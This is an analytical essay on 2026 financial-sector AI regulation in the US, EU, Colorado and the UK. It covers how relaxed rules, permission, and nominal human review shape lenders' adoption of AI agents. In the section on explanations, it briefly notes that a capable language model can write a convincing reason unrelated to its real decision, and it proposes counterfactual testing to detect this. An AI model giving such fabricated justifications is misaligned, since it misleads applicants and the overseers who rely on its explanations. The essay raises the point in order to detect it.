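In April 2026, the US banking agencies relaxed a rule for the newest AI systems by promising not to punish firms, but they did not tell firms where the limits are.

In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management with a looser version, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mostly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before finishing validation if it limits or closely monitors the model. Where examining a model's theory would be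 impractical, a bank can compare the model with others instead, which helps with the problem that British banks raised about opaque models.

The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to determine the right controls. The line may be hard to draw in practice. For example, the guidance covers a model that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads an applicant's payslips and passes the income figure to the scoring model, even though a misread payslip would distort the score.

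The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask banks and the public for information about AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request gathers opinions but creates no rules. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. In June, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, in The Financial Express, reported that regulators were looking more closely at banks' use of AI.

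Commentators have read the exclusion in different ways. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that bankers must work out for themselves how to handle AI agents. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, though from a low base, since few people used generative AI in 2021. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these systems out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, not because banks need no controls.

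Whether relaxing the rules speeds deployment depends on who inside the bank was holding a project back. A business manager who dreaded the paperwork can now move faster, but a risk officer who approves a project only when she can show that the bank meets its supervisors' expectations no longer has the document that set them out. Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables said risk staff were cautious partly because they wanted to be able to demonstrate compliance, and permission to deploy does not by itself help them do that.

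The guidance also defines model risk as potential financial harm from models, so it is not mainly about differences in approval rates between groups. If it leads banks to use more AI, that would be evidence that validation costs, rather than a dispute over fairness, had held them back.

The credit rule is clearer, but it also leaves lenders uncertain. Several asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own results, since other laws may require such checks. The CFPB declined because it thought the necessary guidance was too detailed for a regulation, and it said it had neither the authority nor the expertise to tell lenders how to comply with other laws. A lender that finds a racial gap in its results and switches to a fairer model now has to consider whether someone could call the switch itself disparate treatment.

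| Case | Can firms go ahead? | Do they know where the limit is? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI in US banks | Yes | No |
| US credit rule of 2026 | Yes, outside mortgages and the stricter states | Partly |
| Colorado's insurance law while its test is missing | Yes, for now | No |
| Europe's ban on insurance pricing by sex | No | Yes |

The European insurers in the last row could plan because the line was clear, even though it was a prohibition.

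### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of AI in consequential decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. Governor Jared Polis signed it but objected that it regulated results regardless of intent. The CFPB and consumer advocates are having the same dispute. The legislature never settled it, nor did it specify how large a gap in outcomes would be too large. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then repealed the Act on 14 May, about six weeks before firms had to comply. Its successor, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

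Colorado's repeal is a poor test because the law never took effect, so it could have held firms back only if they expected it to. For two years, Colorado employers could expect a strict and vague rule, and the investment example suggests that some would have waited to adopt AI tools. If so, the use of hiring and lending tools should now rise faster in Colorado than in neighbouring states. The effect may be small, though, because employers elsewhere adopted AI hiring tools during similar disputes.

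The EU also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems just before they were due to start on 2 August 2026, through an amendment that took effect on 27 July. Credit scoring and hiring tools now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. These duties mostly concern procedure, such as documentation, data quality and human oversight, and do not set how equal a lender's approvals must be. The postponement is therefore a better test of whether compliance costs and unfinished standards slowed deployment than of whether disputes over fairness did. European data protection law still restricts decisions that software makes alone.

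Firms that were waiting for the standards are still waiting. But the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before then. A surge just before that date would partly reflect the deadline, and it would be hard to tell how much came from firms that the old timetable had been holding back.

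### What would count as evidence

Little evidence has appeared since July. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) covers the quarter ending 30 June, three weeks before the credit rule took effect. The next quarter's results would include about ten weeks under the new rule. Upstart would be a poor test anyway, because it kept lending with AI throughout its dispute over fairness and so has no stalled system to release.

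The most direct evidence would be a dated record showing that a lender set aside a particular model because of its effect on one group, then revived it after the rule changed and cited the change as the reason. Lenders have little incentive to publish such records, but a regulator could collect them in confidence, as the Bank of England does with its surveys.

A general rise in the use of AI would not show that relaxing the rules sped up deployment, because models improved so much in 2026 that use would probably have risen anyway. But the credit rule applies to some loans and lenders more than others, so researchers could compare AI use where it applies more with AI use where it applies less.

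| Comparison | What it would help to rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Personal loans and mortgages at the same lender | Better AI, bigger budgets or new staff as the cause |
| States with and without their own disparate impact laws | State law as the remaining obstacle |
| Online lenders and banks | The new bank guidance as the cause, since it does not apply to online lenders |

Suppose that between 2025 and 2027 the share of lenders using machine learning rises from 30% to 42% for personal loans and from 20% to 28% for mortgages. Federal liability for effects remains for mortgages, so their rise suggests roughly how much use for personal loans would have risen without the rule. The rule might then account for the other 12 − 8 = 4 percentage points. This assumes that use would otherwise have risen by the same amount for both kinds of loan, which researchers could check against earlier years.

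The bank guidance and the credit rule took effect only 95 days apart, so comparing banks with online lenders helps separate their effects. If banks speed up deployment and online lenders don't, the cost of validation is the more likely explanation.

If lenders have done nothing new by 2028, it would help a little to ask them whether they would use their models if the rule were permanent. Those that would are still waiting for the dispute to end, and the rest have some other reason for holding back.

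American mortgage lenders must report applicants' race to the government, which publishes the figures. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race. As more data comes out, the public will therefore be able to see how approvals change by race for mortgages, where the rule changed least, but will still see almost nothing for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, where it changed most.

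## What does this predict for more capable systems?

By the time anyone can measure the effects of the relaxed rules, institutions will be choosing among much stronger systems than today's. How much those systems speed up deployment depends on what was holding each use back.

### The latest of three dates

An institution can put an AI system to use once the system is good enough, once it costs less than it saves, and once the institution has permission, which includes its own internal sign-off as well as the law. If these happen in years G, C and P, the use goes live in the latest of the three:

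L = max(G, C, P)

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read loan applications and reject applicants on its own. The agent will be good enough in 2027 and cheap enough in 2028, but the bank can't start using it until it gets permission in 2031. Getting permission a year earlier would let the bank start a year earlier, though permission before 2028 wouldn't help further because the agent would still be too expensive. If AI improves faster and the agent is both good and cheap enough by 2027, the bank still can't start until 2031.

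The same bank also has tasks that nobody disputes, and faster progress helps with those. The dates here are invented.

| Task for the agent | Good enough | Cheap enough | Permitted | Goes live | Goes live if it is good and cheap by 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking card payments for fraud | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Reading payslips for a loan officer | 2027 | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 | 2027 |
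| Approving loans alone | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Refusing loans alone | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |

If 90 of the bank's 100 planned uses are like the first two rows, faster progress will bring those 90 forward by a year. The number of uses will then rise quickly, but nothing will change in loan refusals until 2031.

The formula treats the dates as independent, but often they aren't. Some reviews start only when there is a working system to review. If a system is ready in 2027 and its review takes four years, it gets permission in 2031. If it is ready in 2026, it gets permission in 2030. But in Pennsylvania, the Commission had a version of its sentencing formula about seven years before any judge used one, so having it earlier would have made little difference.

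AI can also do some of the work needed to get permission. Relman Colfax took most of two years to find a fairer version of Upstart's model, and agents could train and compare versions much faster. If one of the three years between 2028 and 2031 is spent on testing and paperwork, and agents cut that to a few weeks, the bank could start using agents to refuse loans in 2030. The other two years remain if people are still arguing about how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

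Greater capability can also delay permission. A serious mistake by a powerful agent could make regulators stricter, and a bank with a better agent may seek permission again to give it more authority.

### Which objections would a better system answer?

| Objection | Would a more capable system answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| It makes too many mistakes | Largely, up to the limit of what anyone can predict |
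| It treats similar people differently | Probably |
| Nobody can tell me why it refused me | Partly |
| It judges me by what other people did | Slightly |
| A machine should not decide who goes to jail | No |
| Nobody answers for the decision | No, and the objection may grow |

Language models can give different answers to similar questions when the wording or settings change. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance (July 2026) points out that such differences are hard to justify when a firm has to show why it treated one customer differently from another. The inconsistency is an engineering problem, and better systems will probably reduce it.

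Explanations are a harder problem. The Mills Review suggests that systems combining learned models with explicit rules may help firms show how they reached a result. But a capable language model can also write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. One way to check is to change the input cited as the reason and run the system again. If a refusal letter gives a high card balance as the reason, lowering the balance should lead to an approval or at least bring the application closer to one. Someone with access to the system has to run this test, because applicants can't.

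A more capable system can weaken the complaint about group statistics because it can read much more about the individual. An agent that reads three years of someone's bank transactions relies less on where that person went to college. But it still has to learn from other borrowers what those transactions predict, and many people would mind having their private spending read more than being judged by group statistics.

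Accountability may become a bigger problem as systems improve. The Mills Review predicts that, as AI takes on more of the work, early questions about accuracy will give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress. Suppose a bank's AI agent wrongly recommends refusing 2% of 1,000 applicants, and a person checks each recommendation and has 20 mistakes to catch. A better version is wrong half as often, so the bank lets it decide 100,000 applications alone, and it wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If bank staff used to wrongly refuse 3% of applicants, that is 2,000 fewer wrong refusals, which is a good reason to use the agent. But the 1,000 people still need someone who can review their case and change the decision.

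Widespread use of the best model can also lead firms to make the same mistakes. The Mills Review warns of firms relying on similar models and data. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000, but if they rent the same model, all five will refuse one in ten. Real lenders would fall somewhere in between, though a clearly superior model would move them towards one in ten, because every lender would want to use it.

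### Will institutions stay cautious?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known forecast of slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, because it may transform society but only as people and organisations adopt it. They expect adoption to take decades in high-stakes uses, largely for safety reasons, and note that criminal and insurance risk prediction still relies mostly on simple regression.

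Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view as models improved. In July, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers in a talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. They also announced a new organisation to study such bottlenecks.

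Their critics expect more capable systems to overcome these obstacles. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, but better, and sees no reason why it won't. Cohen (2026) reports in *Don't go quietly into the AI night* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted in May 2026 that most professional work done on computers would be fully automated within 18 months, or by about November 2027.

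The evidence so far on agents in finance fits the slow forecast better. The Mills Review cites estimates by METR, a non-profit that tests AI, of the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take a person, that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Yet only 2% of the British firms surveyed in 2026 gave agents broad autonomy. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bank can't use an agent that fails half the time to decide loans, and models may have improved more slowly at completing tasks reliably.

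Hiring is the critics' strongest example, because AI screening spread there within a few years even though the public dislikes it. So the forecast of slow adoption fits well where someone has to approve a system before anyone can use it, as in banks and courts, and poorly where a manager can turn on a feature.

Even if the slow forecast is right, disputes over values may not be the cause. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan listed the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation as causes of delay. Values play a part in the last of these, though perhaps a small one.

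Software engineering is a useful comparison, because few people think it is unfair for a machine to write code. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. At seven, AI assisted developers. At four, agents did limited tasks such as reviewing code, and at one, several agents worked together under human direction. None had gone further in production, although four were experimenting with more advanced uses. The agents lacked information scattered around the company, their output varied, and the companies had no reliable way, apart from human review, to check that the code did what was intended.

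So companies limit agents even where nobody objects on principle. The sample is small, though, and the field is moving quickly. Narayanan wrote in 2026 that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but still need people. If AI does that much of an uncontested task while its role in loan refusals stays the same, comparing the two would give better evidence about the effect of values than either case alone.

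### Ability and authority

Even if theahura is right that AI will match every human ability, ability does not give anyone authority. A law professor who knows more law than the judge still can't sentence anyone. An AI system would have authority only if people agreed to grant it, though they would have more reason to agree if the system were better.

More capable AI might also change the minds of people who disagree about values. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) recounts telling an employee of an AI lab that she worried regulation would hold up medical progress. The employee replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". Teslo thinks the limit is political will, and gives the example of housing, which has become more expensive although the technology to build it better has existed for decades. But if a vendor can use AI to argue for a risk score, public defenders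 can also use it to argue against one, and the two sides may end up about as far apart as they started.

Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough, leaving people the rest. "Treat applicants fairly" is too vague, but "approve anyone with less than a 10% risk of default, and keep the approval ratio above 0.90" is precise enough. If Narayanan is right, a regulator who settles a dispute over fairness by picking a number also makes the decision easier to automate.

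### What the FCA expects of firms that use agents

British regulators have had to address what a firm must do before it gives an AI agent authority, which American banking agencies left out of their 2026 guidance. The FCA says existing rules apply. Its guidance of 19 October 2026 gives examples of good and poor practice in three areas: treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by Latham & Watkins, reports that firms welcomed the FCA's promise not to write special rules for AI but struggled to see how the existing ones applied in untested situations.

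The examples may not have helped enough. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said that the FCA's findings shed little light on what it expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the industry group's members had wanted worked examples, while others had wanted the FCA to add clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

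In late November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA worries most about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. They must show that they understand how autonomous the system is, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

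Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm, so an executive may want a person to check an AI agent's refusals even when the agent makes fewer mistakes than the person. No firm that responded to the Mills Review wanted to change this arrangement, and A&O Shearman expects it to stay (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). Hardly anyone disputes that someone should answer for a refused loan, so settling disagreements about values would not remove this limit on AI.

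Sheldon Mills, who led the review, describes five roles for the person working with an AI system: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver signs off the AI's actions, while an observer watches it act within set limits. Most disputes over authority concern the step from approver to observer. Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first and to keep stronger controls where an action matters to a customer. He writes that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework" or with what British society wants. In effect, he predicts that permission will be the last of the three dates, although he also expects many firms to have given AI much more autonomy by 2030.

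### When the customer has an agent too

Customers don't need a bank's permission to use AI. In the Mills Review's consumer research, one in five British adults were open to AI making financial decisions for them, and about 26% trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise a customer's AI agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders.

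A customer's AI agent could get around a cautious bank, but only in decisions that belong to the customer. It can move their savings to a better account or switch their insurer, whatever their current bank's views on autonomous AI, but it can't approve their mortgage because that decision belongs to the lender.

Applicants' use of AI agents might still put pressure on lenders, the way job applicants put pressure on recruiters. Suppose people who used to apply to two lenders send an agent to apply to ten. If each lender's staff spent ten minutes on each of 100 applications a day, or about 17 hours of work, they would now need 83 hours. Lenders would have a strong reason to automate refusals, and a rule requiring a person to check each refusal would become five times as expensive to follow. It is hard to predict whether lenders would press for a change in the rule or just check less carefully.

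### When human review becomes a signature

Better software makes a required human review more likely to become a formality. Suppose a reviewer who costs the bank $40 an hour spends ten minutes on each refusal and catches every mistake.

| Share of refusals that are wrong | Files read to find one mistake | Reviewer's time | Cost per mistake found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 1.7 hours | $67 |
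| 1% | 100 | 17 hours | $667 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 hours | $6,667 |

If the bank earns $300 on a loan, careful review stops paying for itself once fewer than about 2% of refusals are wrong. The bank then has a reason to give reviewers less time. Reviewers also have less reason to look closely, since at a 1% error rate someone who signs off on everything will be right 99% of the time. The Mills Review warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or rely too readily on the AI. Alvanakis and colleagues found that human review becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more, even among engineers who want to catch mistakes.

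The person refused may lose far more than $300, so human review shouldn't stop at the bank's break-even point. But some limit is needed, since few people would spend $6,667 to correct each wrong refusal of a small loan, though they might well spend it to keep an innocent person out of jail. As error rates fall, the disagreement about human review becomes one about how much a fair hearing is worth, which can't be resolved by improving the software.

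If a bank's reviewer overrules only one in 1,000 of the software's refusals, either the software is excellent or the reviewer isn't reading the files. To check whether the reviewer is reading them, the bank can add 100 files that contain deliberate mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. A regulator could ask for that number, which would be better evidence of human review than a policy stating that a person makes the final decision.

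Nominal human review also changes the three-date model. The bank that won't have permission for automatic refusals until 2031 could have its agent recommend refusals from 2028 and pay someone to sign them. By 2031, its records would show that people had made these decisions, although software had been making them for three years.

People can be more useful elsewhere in the process than reviewing every file. Narayanan argues in the same note that they don't need to be involved in every task if the whole process has enough points where they can oversee it. A lender might check a random sample thoroughly, let refused applicants appeal to someone with time to read the file, and give one person the power to switch the agent off. This would satisfy people who care about catching errors, but not those who think each person is owed a human decision, which laws such as California's on denied medical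 claims require.

### Use that nobody records

Staff can also use more AI than official records show, because some use tools their employer never approved. A loan officer might paste an applicant's file into a public chatbot and copy its recommendation. The bank would record a human decision, its validators would never test the chatbot, and the applicant could not find out that it had played a part.

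How often this happens in consequential decisions is unknown. Alvanakis and colleagues added a "Level 0" to their scale for people who use AI tools that their organisation has not provided, but none of their 12 companies was at that level, perhaps because they recruited companies already interested in AI. There is some sign of it in courts, where it seems unlikely that every judge and lawyer involved in the cases of invented citations was using an approved tool.

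A ban may hide use without stopping it, as happened when police under facial recognition bans asked neighbouring forces to run searches. Cheaper and more capable tools make it more tempting to get around a ban. The consultant Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, argues that doing nothing isn't neutral for an organisation, because the tools arrive anyway and people's habits determine how they are used. Offering staff an approved tool that keeps a log would at least make the use visible.

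### Four predictions

There are three competing explanations. Disputes over values may hold back contested uses, safety and organisational change may hold back all high-stakes uses, or competition and capable agents may overcome both obstacles. The numbers in the table are rough guesses about where the explanations' predictions differ.

| By the end of | What to check | If disputes over values are the bottleneck | If safety and organisational change are | If caution gives way |
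| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | Do agents handle most new applications at large lenders and insurers from start to finish? | Only where the answer is yes; people still make the refusals | At very few firms | At most firms, refusals included |
| 2028 | What share of British financial firms let agents start payments, and what share let them approve outcomes for customers? | Over 30% for payments, under 10% for customer outcomes | Under 15% for both | Over 30% for both |
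| 2029 | Has California let software deny medical claims without a clinician? | No | Perhaps, after trials show it is safe | Yes, or clinicians sign within seconds |
| 2030 | Can software alone release or jail a defendant before trial in any US state? | Release in several states, jail in none | Neither | Both |

The 2027 row allows one month beyond the deadline in Suleyman's forecast. The 2028 row depends on the Bank of England and the FCA continuing to survey firms every two years, reporting payments and customer outcomes separately, and getting answers from the same firms both times. At most 9% of firms expected to use agents for either in 2026.

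The 2027 and 2029 tests could give misleading results if staff sign whatever the agent recommends, because their firm would still report that people make the refusals. Those rows need the test with deliberate mistakes, or at least the time reviewers spend on each file. California is probably the clearest case of the four, because better software can't satisfy its rule on denied claims, and only the legislature or the courts can change that rule.
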